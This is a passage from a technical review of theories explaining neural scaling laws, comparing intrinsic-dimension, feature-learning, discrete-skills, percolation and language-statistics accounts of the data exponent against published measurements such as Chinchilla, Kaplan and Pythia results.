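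Their other image experiments do support a link between the exponent and the inputs. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the error but had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding random noise to the images affected the exponent strongly. At least for these related tasks, the exponent depended more on the images than on the labels.

### Tests on language

The evidence is weakest for language. Kaplan and colleagues' model-size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 under the 4/d rule, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 inside a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This is compatible with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, but it is hardly a successful prediction. The measurement is also uncertain, because the method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions and gave a dimension of only about 7 when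 applied to the tokens of a single passage.

Havrilla and Liao reported much closer agreement. They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple artificial stories, varying the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. For web text they estimated a dimension of about 16, which gives an exponent of 0.11 under their 2/(d + 2) rule. The measured exponents ranged from 0.10 to 0.15, and the predictions were within about 0.02 of them. The stories had the lowest estimated dimension and the highest exponent, as the theory predicts.

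This test is less demanding than it seems, because a guess of 0.125 for all three corpora would have been within 0.025 of every measurement. Havrilla and Liao also fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, although the theory describes the excess loss. The two Chinchilla data exponents come from fits with a floor, and under the 2/(d + 2) rule they would require text to have only three to five dimensions. But under the 4/d rule, a dimension of 16 gives an exponent of 0.25, close to the lower Chinchilla value of 0.28. With several formulas to choose from, and estimates of the dimension ranging from 16 to over 90 for similar models and similar text, the theory can fit almost any published exponent. Theories that start from the statistics of words do not need an estimate of d.

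One prediction can be tested without measuring the dimension d. If the exponents for model size and dataset size are 2/d and 2/(d + 2), then a model-size exponent of α implies a data exponent of α/(1 + α). The linear model of Lin and colleagues has the same relation. Havrilla and Liao applied it to the original Chinchilla fit, where a model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. The corrected fit agrees less well, because its model-size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. The relation always makes the data exponent smaller than the model-size exponent, whereas Sharma and Kaplan had already noted that the data exponent was slightly larger in almost all earlier measurements.

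### What if the network learns its own features?

A serious objection to the kernel calculation is that it assumes fixed features, while nearly all practical networks learn theirs. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that if a linear theory fully described a trained transformer, the transformer would be equivalent to a linear model, yet no linear model has performed as well as a transformer despite extensive research. Experiments in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* also showed that networks that learn features can improve faster than the fixed-feature theory predicts.

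The geometric account avoids part of this objection because it allows a network to learn its own representation of the data. But Sharma and Kaplan measure d inside trained networks, so their theory connects two properties of a trained network and cannot predict the exponent from the raw data alone.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the kernel model by letting training strengthen useful features, which then speeds up further learning. If the loss with fixed features falls as a power law in the number of training steps, with an exponent r below 1, feature learning raises the exponent to 2r/(1 + r). An exponent of 1/3 becomes 1/2, so halving the loss takes 4 times as many steps instead of 8. In one-pass training, where every step uses new examples, taking fewer steps also means using less data. The exponent nearly doubles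 for the hardest tasks, where r is close to 0, and does not change when r is 1 or more. In many of their experiments, with networks fitting simple functions and classifying images, the kernel spectrum at the start of training was enough to predict the improved curve, even though the features later changed.

Other work derives data exponents directly for networks that learn features. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, and Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, both study students that learn from a teacher whose features decline in importance as i^(−γ). A feature's contribution to the squared output is then i^(−2γ). With noisy data, a student can detect the feature only if this contribution exceeds about 1/n, leaving aside factors that depend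 on the size of the input. It therefore learns about n^(1/(2γ)) features from n examples. Each learned feature still carries an estimation error of about 1/n, and the features it misses add a similar total, so the error falls as

n^(1/(2γ)) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/(2γ)))

With γ = 1, a hundred times the data reveals ten times as many features and cuts the error tenfold.

Defilippis and colleagues obtained this exponent for two simplified kinds of two-layer network, if weight decay is well chosen. With too little weight decay, the error can level off or rise as the network fits noise. Nguyen and Barbier studied the best possible predictor for a network with one hidden layer. In their theory, the student learns features one at a time, each in a sudden jump, and the error falls as 1/n once it has learned them all. Their derivation is not rigorous, but its predictions agree with simulations of a teacher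 with 100 features. Students trained by an ordinary method also came close to the predicted curves.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) shows more generally that step-like learning can add up to any steadily falling curve, and that this curve is a power law when the correlations in the data follow a power law. This makes the smooth account similar to theories based on separate facts and skills. A model based on percolation, the study of how random links form clusters, combines the two.

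These results answer the objection that power laws depend on fixed features, but they still assume that feature importance follows a power law. γ would have to be about 0.7 or 0.8 to match the two Chinchilla data exponents. Nguyen and Barbier point to word frequencies and the spectra of natural images as reasons to expect a power law, but acknowledge that neither directly measures feature importance.

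It is also unclear whether the result extends to deep networks. When Nguyen and Barbier added a second hidden layer, the student learned nothing until the number of examples was comparable to the width of the first layer times the input size. Well beyond that point, the error fell as 1/n, whatever the relative importance of the features, instead of following the slow power law of the one-layer model.

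## Can rare facts and skills explain the power law?

Another family of theories treats learning as acquiring many separate facts and skills, from the most common to the rarest, rather than filling in ever finer detail, as the theories of smooth structure do. Every paragraph a language model trains on uses the most common rules of grammar, but the capital of a small country may appear only a few times in billions of words. In these theories, the loss keeps falling because something rarer is always left to learn.

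### A learner that only memorizes

Hutter conjectured that any explanation of the power law must assume data of unbounded complexity, and built about the simplest model with that property. The data are drawn from an infinite list of items, each with a fixed label, and item i appears with probability p_i. The learner stores every item it sees along with its label, so it errs only on items it has not seen before.

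The next item is i with probability p_i, and the chance that none of the n training examples was item i is (1 − p_i)^n. The expected error is therefore

E_n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

Suppose that p_i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), where α now describes the data. After n examples, the learner has almost certainly seen any item with a probability well above 1/n, and has probably missed any item well below it. The boundary is the rank k at which p_k = 1/n, so k grows as n^(1/(1+α)). The error is roughly the total probability of everything beyond k:

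Σ_{i>k} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ k^(−α) / α ∝ n^(−α/(1+α))

The kernel calculation used the same sum but gave an exponent of α, because n examples determine about n patterns in that setting. Here, n examples include only about n^(1/(1+α)) different items, since most examples repeat common ones.

With α = 1/2, the exponent is 1/3 and item i has a probability of 0.383/i^1.5. In 1,000 examples, item 1 appears about 383 times, item 10 about 12 times and item 53 about once.

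| Training examples | Rank of the item expected once | Chance that the next item is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 | 9.4% |
| 8,000 | 211 | 4.7% |
| 64,000 | 843 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,272 | 0.9% |

Eight times the data takes the learner four times further down the list and halves the error.

The result depends on the power law in the data. If m items are all equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, much faster than in real networks. The model therefore explains the power law in the error by assuming one in the data, and it leaves open why the things a network has to learn should follow a power law with the right exponent.

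Words are an obvious candidate because their frequencies follow a power law. Hutter tried the words of a book and found that frequency fell roughly as 1/i, which makes α, and therefore the data exponent given by the formula, about zero. The error on this word list still followed a rough power law for a while, then fell faster because the list was finite. The two Chinchilla data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 would require an α of about 0.39 or 0.59, so the items cannot simply be words.

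### From facts to skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the memorized items with skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, a method for adding numbers or the ability to continue a numbered list. They assume that a network has either learned a skill or not, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+α)). If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to n^(−α), by the same sum as before.

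The exponent for each resource depends on how many skills the resource lets the network learn. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k that use skill k, so the network learns the (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)) most common skills, and the data exponent is α/(1+α). Raising τ from 1 to 100 multiplies the data needed to reach any given loss by 100 but doesn't change the exponent. One-pass training gives the same exponent if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k.

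With α = 1/2, halving the excess loss takes 4 times the parameters or 8 times the data. A larger network immediately has room for rarer skills, but most of the extra data is more examples of skills the network already has. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* applies this picture to repeated text. Further passes over a corpus don't add new rare skills, so the amount of unique data limits how rare a skill the model can learn.

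The skills theory can be tested without counting any skills, because it predicts that if the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data is α/(1+α). Havrilla and Liao's geometric theory predicts the same relation, and the corrected Chinchilla fit conflicts with both theories. Kaplan and colleagues' results also conflict with both, since their model-size exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. The same relation also follows from one-pass training of a linear model and from a trade-off between fit and complexity in singular learning theory, so even if the measurements had matched, they would not have shown that networks learn discrete skills.

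### Sparse parity

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions. Each input has 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 tasks. For each task, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and it has to discover which three. Task frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

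They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The overall loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponents of 0.4 for model size and 0.29 for data, although the results for model size were noisier. But the loss on any one task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, and the networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent.

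Parity suits the theory unusually well because any two of the three bits carry no information about the answer, so a network gains nothing from a partial solution. The experiment shows that sudden steps can add up to a smooth power law, but a language model can partly succeed at most of what it learns.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified version of this problem exactly in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Their model has the skills built in and learns only the strength of each, which is the product of two adjustable numbers. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the strength stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at its target. Progress on a skill depends only on its frequency multiplied by the training time, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. Nam and colleagues proved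 the exponents α for model size and α/(1+α) for data, and added α/(2+α) for computation, which is 1/5 when α = 1/2.

A real network also has to learn which bits matter, which slows it down. Nam and colleagues measured this delay in a two-layer network learning one skill and summarized it in a single constant. With that constant fixed, they used their formula to predict when a network would learn each of five skills. They set α = 0.6, which makes the fifth skill about 13 times rarer than the first, so it should take about 13 times as many steps to learn. The predicted curves matched the network's well. Nam and colleagues also fitted similar one-constant versions of the formula for dataset size and model size.

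### Skills and surfaces from one source

Neither of these models explains why skill frequencies should follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive one from percolation theory. The model treats every possible input as a point on a many-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both, as it might for two similar chess positions but not for a chess position and a sonnet. Links occur with some probability, and each cluster of linked points is a task that a network can learn as a unit.

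When links are rare, the data form small, separate clusters, which merge as links become more common until one giant cluster holds most of the data. At the threshold between these two regimes, there are clusters of every size, and the number of clusters with s points falls as s^(−5/2) in six or more dimensions. Data at or below the threshold therefore look like a list of separate skills, while data above it look like the single smooth surface that Sharma and Kaplan assumed.

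Each cluster is also a surface with its own dimension, d, so a network has to come across the cluster and then fill in its detail. With D examples, the loss is approximately

L ≈ A₁ / D^(α/(1+α)) + A₂ / D^(c/d)

where c is 2 for constant pieces and 4 for sloping ones, as in the geometric theory. The term with the smaller exponent dominates once data are plentiful. At the threshold, Brill obtains d = 4 and α = 1. With sloping pieces, the exponents of the two terms are then 1/2 and 1, so skills set the pace and the data exponent is 1/2.

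That is well above both Chinchilla values. The smooth term could produce 0.28 or 0.37 if d were about 14 or 11, respectively, but dimensions that high occur only above the threshold, where one surface dominates and separate skills matter little. If text fits this model at all, its data exponent suggests that it lies on the smooth side of the threshold.

The value α = 1 is doubtful. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least that large. Since the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), rank falls as s^(−3/2). Brill instead takes rank to be proportional to the share of points in those clusters, which falls as s^(−1/2). If rank is the number of clusters, cluster size would fall only as k^(−2/3) with rank k, too slowly for the sum over rare clusters to converge, and the quantization model would no longer give a power law. Brill tested the theory only on simulated percolation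 data.

### Counting skills in a language model

An independent test would be to find a language model's skills, count how often each is used and check whether the frequencies give the right α. Michaud and colleagues attempted this with Pythia, a family of open language models. Across the first six models, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequency of the k-th skill should fall as k^(−1.083).

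To find the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they calculated the gradient, which measures how changing each parameter would alter the loss on that token. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the team grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed.

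Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest groups, size fell as k^(−1.24). Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with their prediction of 1.083. It is also consistent with very different scaling exponents. Chinchilla's model-size exponent of 0.35, from a fit that includes a floor, implies a slope of 1.35, which is closer to 1.24 than the predicted 1.083 is. Slopes of 1.04 and 1.44, the ends of a 0.2 margin, imply data exponents of 0.04 and 0.31. Halving the excess loss would take about 67 million times as much data at a slope of 1.04 and 10 times as much at 1.44.

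The sample also includes only tokens that the smallest model already predicts well, so it leaves out the skills that matter most for scaling, which are the rarer ones that larger models go on to learn. With 1,000 groups, each group holds ten tokens on average. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that this kind of method finds skills only after training, and that the results often don't correspond to skills a person would recognize.

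Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through much larger experiments, with over 110 training runs, models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters, and up to 300 billion training tokens. For each token in a fixed test set, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. The drop in a token's loss had a similar shape whether it came early or late, and the learning times followed a power law. Combining one average drop with the distribution of learning times closely reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. This held over the course of a run, across models trained on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and across model sizes.

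However, Wang and colleagues calculated the learning times from the same losses they set out to explain. If the excess loss falls as D^(−β), it falls at a rate proportional to D^(−(1+β)). When each token's loss drops in one short step of similar size, the number of steps at each dataset size must follow the same power law as that rate. The distribution of learning times therefore restates the slope of the curve without explaining it. To explain the slope, they would have to predict the learning times from something counted in the text. They found that learning times were broadly consistent with token frequency and with how far back the relevant context lies, but did not derive the distribution from either.

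### Are skills discrete and independent?

Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that skills are discrete. When they plotted the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a few tokens showed one sharp drop, but most improved at several model sizes. They suggested that most tokens depend on many skills at once, as height depends on many genes, but conceded that it could be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. Even the sharp drops could have been noise, because the team had only one training run for each model size.

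The newer experiments partly settle the question of noise. Wang and colleagues compared three runs with different random seeds, and the same token's loss tended to drop at the same point with a similar shape. When they gave more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned in the next stage of training, the validation loss fell 11% faster. So tokens do have characteristic learning times, but this doesn't show that each token is learned suddenly. An S-curve with an adjustable width can fit a gradual decline as well as a sudden one, and if a token's loss drops several times, the curve picks out only the largest drop.

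The assumption that skills are independent has held up less well. The original paper already acknowledged that skills might form a hierarchy. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), a 2025 paper co-written by Michaud found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. In Minniti and colleagues' own theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For example, computing x⁸ is hard from scratch but easy for a network that has learned to square numbers.

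They tested this on parity tasks that build on one another. In one experiment, each answer combined a part specific to the task with a part shared by all tasks, and the task-specific part alone determined the answer half the time. The loss on one such task fell to half a bit, stayed there until the network learned the shared part, and then dropped to near zero. The order of learning also depended on the data mixture. Networks learned the basic tasks first when advanced tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the basic tasks they built on, but at 5 times as often, they learned most of the advanced tasks directly, without the basic ones.

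Difficulty changes the exponents as well. Suppose that skill k needs a number of examples proportional to k^δ instead of a fixed number. The last skill learned satisfies D·k^(−(1+α)) ∝ k^δ, which gives a data exponent of α/(1+α+δ). With α = 1/2, raising δ from 0 to 1/2 lowers this exponent from 1/3 to 1/4. Similarly, if rarer skills take up more parameters, in proportion to k^ε, the exponent for model size becomes α/(1+ε).

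This removes the conflict with the corrected Chinchilla fit, since α = 0.59, δ = 0 and ε = 0.68 give its exponents of 0.37 for data and 0.35 for model size. But the two extra constants, δ and ε, would let the theory match almost any other pair of exponents. Minniti and colleagues built their test data so that both constants should be zero. The measured exponents for model size were within 6% of the predictions, while those for data differed by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted. They have not yet tested the theory on natural language. There, the exponents could count as evidence for it only if someone first measured δ and ε separately.

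## Can the exponent be predicted from the statistics of language?

Theories based on smooth structure need the intrinsic dimension of text, and theories based on skills need the frequency of each skill. Both are hard to measure. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart) instead predicts the data exponent from two other properties of a corpus: how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding text gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants, so it is easier to refute than the other two kinds of theory.

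### From correlations to an exponent

Some pairs of tokens occur near each other more often than they would by chance. If "doctor" appears in a text, "patient" is more likely than usual to appear five tokens later. The correlation between two tokens at distance n is the probability that they appear n tokens apart, minus what that probability would be if they were independent. For each distance n, these correlations form a matrix with one entry for every pair of tokens. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues assume that this value falls as n^(−β). Here β is a property of the text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues use the same letter for the data exponent.

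A network has to find these correlations in a finite sample. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have a random error of about 1/√D, for the same reason that an average of coin tosses does. Leaving out constants, a correlation stands out from this noise only if

n^(−β) > D^(−1/2), which means n < D^(1/(2β))

The prediction horizon, n* = D^(1/(2β)), is the greatest distance at which D tokens of text are enough to detect any dependence between tokens.

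The other statistic is H_n, the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. No predictor that sees only those n tokens can have a lower average loss. H_n falls towards a limit H_∞ as n grows, and the theory assumes that H_n − H_∞ falls as n^(−γ).

Suppose that a network makes nearly perfect use of the context within its horizon and no use of anything further back. Its loss is then about H_n at n = n*, so

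L(D) − H_∞ ∝ (D^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). It is larger when extra context helps more and smaller when correlations fade faster. With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much data and cuts the excess loss by 20%. Halving the excess loss takes a horizon 8.4 times as long and about 43 times as much data.

### Measuring β and γ

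The team measured β by counting pairs of tokens in two corpora. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlations followed a power law over a wide range, and the team fitted 15 distances up to 200 tokens. In WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the slope changed with distance. The team fitted only six distances up to 32 tokens there, because their networks' horizons fell within that range.

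γ can't be estimated by counting because there are too many possible contexts. With the team's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are 67 million contexts of two tokens and 550 billion of three. The team instead trained networks on increasing amounts of text and recorded the average loss at each context length. This loss cannot be lower than H_n, and for short contexts it converged to a fixed curve as the data grew. The slope of that curve on logarithmic axes gives γ. Different kinds of transformer gave consistent values. The curve was also similar for Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and for infini-gram, which predicts from counts of matching passages. The WikiText value is less certain because it is based on only three points.

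| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted data exponent, eight smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss, by the prediction | 43 times | 137 times |

The uncertainty in β matters most. Within the error bar for WikiText, halving the excess loss could take 65 to 390 times as much data.

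### Comparison with trained networks

To fit the exponents, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset size and checked that larger networks did no better. They repeated this for several maximum context lengths and used the lowest loss at each dataset size. The fitted exponents agree with the predictions, but they depend somewhat on the range of dataset sizes included in the fit. For TinyStories, the interval is 0.177–0.195 for the five smallest datasets and 0.149–0.175 for the twelve smallest. The theory predicts some flattening once the horizon approaches the longest context a network can accept. The curve would also flatten if the loss were nearing its floor.

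The team fitted both γ and the learning curves to the total loss, although the theory describes the excess above the floor. The comparison is still fair if the loss really equals H_n at the horizon, because a floor then bends both curves in the same way. But 0.185 and 0.141 are not comparable with the two Chinchilla exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, which come from fits with a floor. With WikiText's β, the Chinchilla exponents would require a γ of about 0.5 or 0.7.

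Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095 is a fairer comparison because their fit also had no floor. That exponent would require a γ of about 0.18. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) provides a rough check on this value. Across ten corpora, the influence of earlier text on a model's predictions fell with distance, with an average exponent of 1.18 when measured in nats. If this influence is the drop in loss from one more token of context, the exponent equals γ + 1 and γ is 0.18. The corpora differ from Kaplan and colleagues', so the match could easily be chance.

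The learning curves for individual context lengths provide a more demanding test. A token n places back becomes useful only after about n^(2β) tokens of training, so each context length has its own curve. If the theory is right, dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make these curves coincide. They did for both corpora. For TinyStories, the match was visibly worse with β outside its error bar or γ outside the range 0.31 to 0.34.

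The team judged the collapse by eye. LLaMA-style networks trained on TinyStories were the one exception. Their curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, which would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but their overall learning curve agreed with 0.185. The team did not explain the discrepancy.

Two corpora are also a small sample. Their predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, although the fitted ones differ more clearly and in the predicted order. Corpora with very different statistics would test the prediction better, especially against Liu and Gore, whose exponent of 1/3 should not depend on the text.

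### Learning quickly within the horizon

The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its horizon well. If the loss at a fixed context length n approaches H_n as D^(−δ), the overall data exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The two text statistics, γ and β, therefore determine the exponent only if δ is larger than γ/(2β).

Shallow networks and kernel methods, which have fixed features, should fail this condition. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and these methods need training examples close to each context they are tested on. A deep network can learn that many different phrases play the same role and represent them the same way, which leaves far fewer combinations to learn.

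The team tested the condition on TinyStories with contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length, they used only datasets at least ten times larger than the threshold, so that a longer horizon could not explain any improvement. The loss approached its floor faster than D^(−0.185) at every length. However, they chose each floor to give the straightest line, and a floor set too high makes the exponent look larger. The test also covered only one type of network, one corpus and short contexts.

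### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) provides clearer evidence about depth, using an artificial language called the random hierarchy model. The model generates a sequence in levels, much as a grammar expands a sentence into phrases and phrases into words. One of m equally likely rules replaces a starting symbol with a group of s symbols, and each of those symbols then expands in the same way. The rules are chosen at random, except that no two symbols can produce the same group, so a group always identifies the symbol it came from.

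Networks in this experiment had to identify the starting symbol from the finished sequence. With L levels, n_c possible starting symbols and m rules per symbol, deep networks needed about n_c·m^L examples, while two-layer networks needed a number proportional to the total number of possible sequences. For 8 starting symbols, 8 rules per symbol and three levels, with each symbol expanding into a pair at each level, n_c·m^L is 4,096, and there are about 17 million possible sequences. Deep networks also failed when training left their features almost unchanged, so depth alone was not enough.

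In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) applied the model to predicting the last token of a sequence. Tokens whose common ancestor lies many levels up are only weakly correlated, so detecting the correlation takes more data. In their experiments, the loss fell in steps as larger datasets revealed higher levels.

As in the skills theory, these steps together produce a power law. With 16 symbols, 4 rules for each and groups of two, the grammar allows 64 of the 256 possible pairs. Learning each further level takes m², or 16, times as much data and cuts the excess loss to about a quarter, which gives a data exponent of 1/2. The general formula, γ/(2β), gives the same exponent. Each level doubles the distance between tokens and cuts both the correlation and the excess entropy to a quarter, so β and γ are both 2.

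Cagnetta and Wyart also tested the idea of a horizon on real text, using networks that read individual characters. They measured a β of about 1.4 in Shakespeare's plays, so doubling the useful context should take about 7 times as much data. Networks with shorter contexts stopped improving at smaller dataset sizes, consistent with this rule. They did not predict the data exponent, because that also requires γ.

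The type of network can change the exponent in this artificial language. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. A convolutional network can learn a rule where the correlations are strongest and apply it everywhere. Each further level therefore takes m times as much data rather than m² times as much, so the exponent doubles, from 1/2 to 1 in the example above. Their experiments confirmed the difference. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position at first improved at the same rate as the convolutional ones, then slowed to the transformers' rate.

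So γ/(2β) is not a hard limit on learning, at least for data of this kind. But the convolutional networks had a large advantage because their layers matched the levels of the grammar exactly. How much data a network needs may also depend on what it predicts. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) argues that the amount depends on the longest path through the tree between the input and the target. A network that predicts its own internal representations of nearby text could therefore need less data than one that predicts tokens.

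### Hilberg's hypothesis and word frequencies

The assumption that H_n falls as a power law is much older than neural scaling laws. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, traces it to the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg. In 1990, Hilberg took results from Claude Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed the next character of a text, and replotted them on logarithmic axes. About a dozen points lay close to a straight line, and he proposed that the total entropy of n characters grows roughly as √n.

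The entropy of each new character would then fall as n^(−1/2), so γ would be 1/2 and a long enough text would become completely predictable. Shannon's data covered only about 100 characters, and Dębowski considers complete predictability unrealistic. The relaxed hypothesis adds a floor, h, for the entropy per token, so the total entropy of n tokens is hn plus a term proportional to n^(1−γ).

Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski tested both versions in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016) by compressing 20 corpora in six languages. They found a positive floor and an exponent that was nearly the same in every language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues quote a γ of 0.23 from this work, slightly below their own values. But the compression program starts untrained and learns from the text as it compresses it, so the results mix the benefit of more context with that of more training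 data and give only rough support for a separate γ.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starts from word frequencies instead. If frequencies follow a power law, the number of different words in a text of t tokens grows as t^b, with b below 1. The Santa Fe process is essentially the list of items that Hutter's memorizing learner faces. Each fact in it is surprising only the first time, so the total surprise from new facts also grows as t^b. This gives Hilberg's law and Hutter's data exponent, 1 − b. With b = 0.8, an estimate from the compression experiments, the data exponent is 0.2, about twice what Kaplan and colleagues measured.

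For more general text, Dębowski proves only an upper limit on the exponent. A network trained on D tokens cannot predict better than an ideal reader who has all D tokens as context, so its excess loss cannot fall faster than D^(−γ) if Hilberg's law holds across the whole corpus. The formula γ/(2β) stays below this limit when β is above 1/2, as it is in both corpora. In the theory behind this formula, a network falls short of the ideal reader because it has to find correlations in noisy data, so its horizon covers only D^(1/(2β)) tokens.

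Word frequencies may not determine the exponent when text has a hierarchical structure. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes some rules of the random hierarchy model much more common than others, with frequencies that follow a power law. The exponent for next-token prediction still depends only on the hierarchy, though the frequencies do matter for classification.

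Power-law statistics in the data may not be necessary for a power law in the loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained networks on random walks through graphs, using data with no power-law correlations, and still found power-law scaling. The data exponent also fell as they moved from simple sequences, in which each token depends only on the previous one, to natural language. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that language statistics set the exponent for text, although they still could.

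### Longer contexts and larger datasets

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues estimate that even their largest datasets give a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading models accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. With TinyStories' β, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data. A network could reach that horizon with less data if it learned a rule at short range and applied it at long range, as the convolutional networks did in the artificial language.

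The two exponents may also change at longer range. WikiText's correlations follow a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory predicts a bend in the learning curve once the horizon passes that point. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a theory of random grammars with the losses of large language models at different context lengths. The random-grammar theory fits most of the data well, but the loss of the Qwen and Llama models at first falls faster than a power law. Their loss also keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the predicted loss has nearly levelled off.

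Finally, the method does not yet predict the exponent from text alone. Counting token pairs in a new corpus gives β, but finding γ requires training at least one good network on that corpus. This is still less work than measuring a full learning curve, which requires training a separate network for each dataset size.

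## Could the training procedure set the exponent instead of the data?

The theories covered so far trace the data exponent to a property of the data, such as the dimension of a surface, the frequencies of skills or the statistics of a corpus. Liu and Gore argue instead that today's language models all share one set of exponents, which come from how the networks are built and trained. In their view, the data change only the coefficients, which set the height of each curve. They propose

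L = L₀ + c_D / D^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

where L₀ is the irreducible loss, m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers.

If they are right, better text cannot make the data curve steeper, but it can still lower the curve by reducing c_D. Doubling c_D means a model needs eight times as much data to reach the same data term. They estimate c_D at about 2,200 for Pythia and 1,100 for Chinchilla, and suggest that Pythia's large batches explain part of the difference.

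### Why peaked predictions are slow to learn

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. When only one token is plausible, its score has to be far above the rest, so the network must learn scores with a large spread, s.

In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the exponent for a one-layer network that learns to copy the probabilities of a fixed "teacher". The argument is easier to follow in a simplified case where only two tokens are in contention and the better one is always correct. If g is the gap between their scores when the spread is 1, then the gap at spread s is s·g and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−sg)). For an example with g = 0.5, the loss falls from 0.31 nats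 at s = 2 to 0.007 at s = 10. But where g is much smaller than 1/s, the network still gives the two tokens nearly equal probabilities, and the loss is close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

If the data include close calls of every size, the share of examples with a gap below 1/s is proportional to 1/s. These examples make up nearly all the remaining loss, so L ∝ 1/s. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 1/s²:

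ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Halving the loss requires doubling s, which takes eight times as much training time because fewer and fewer examples still increase s.

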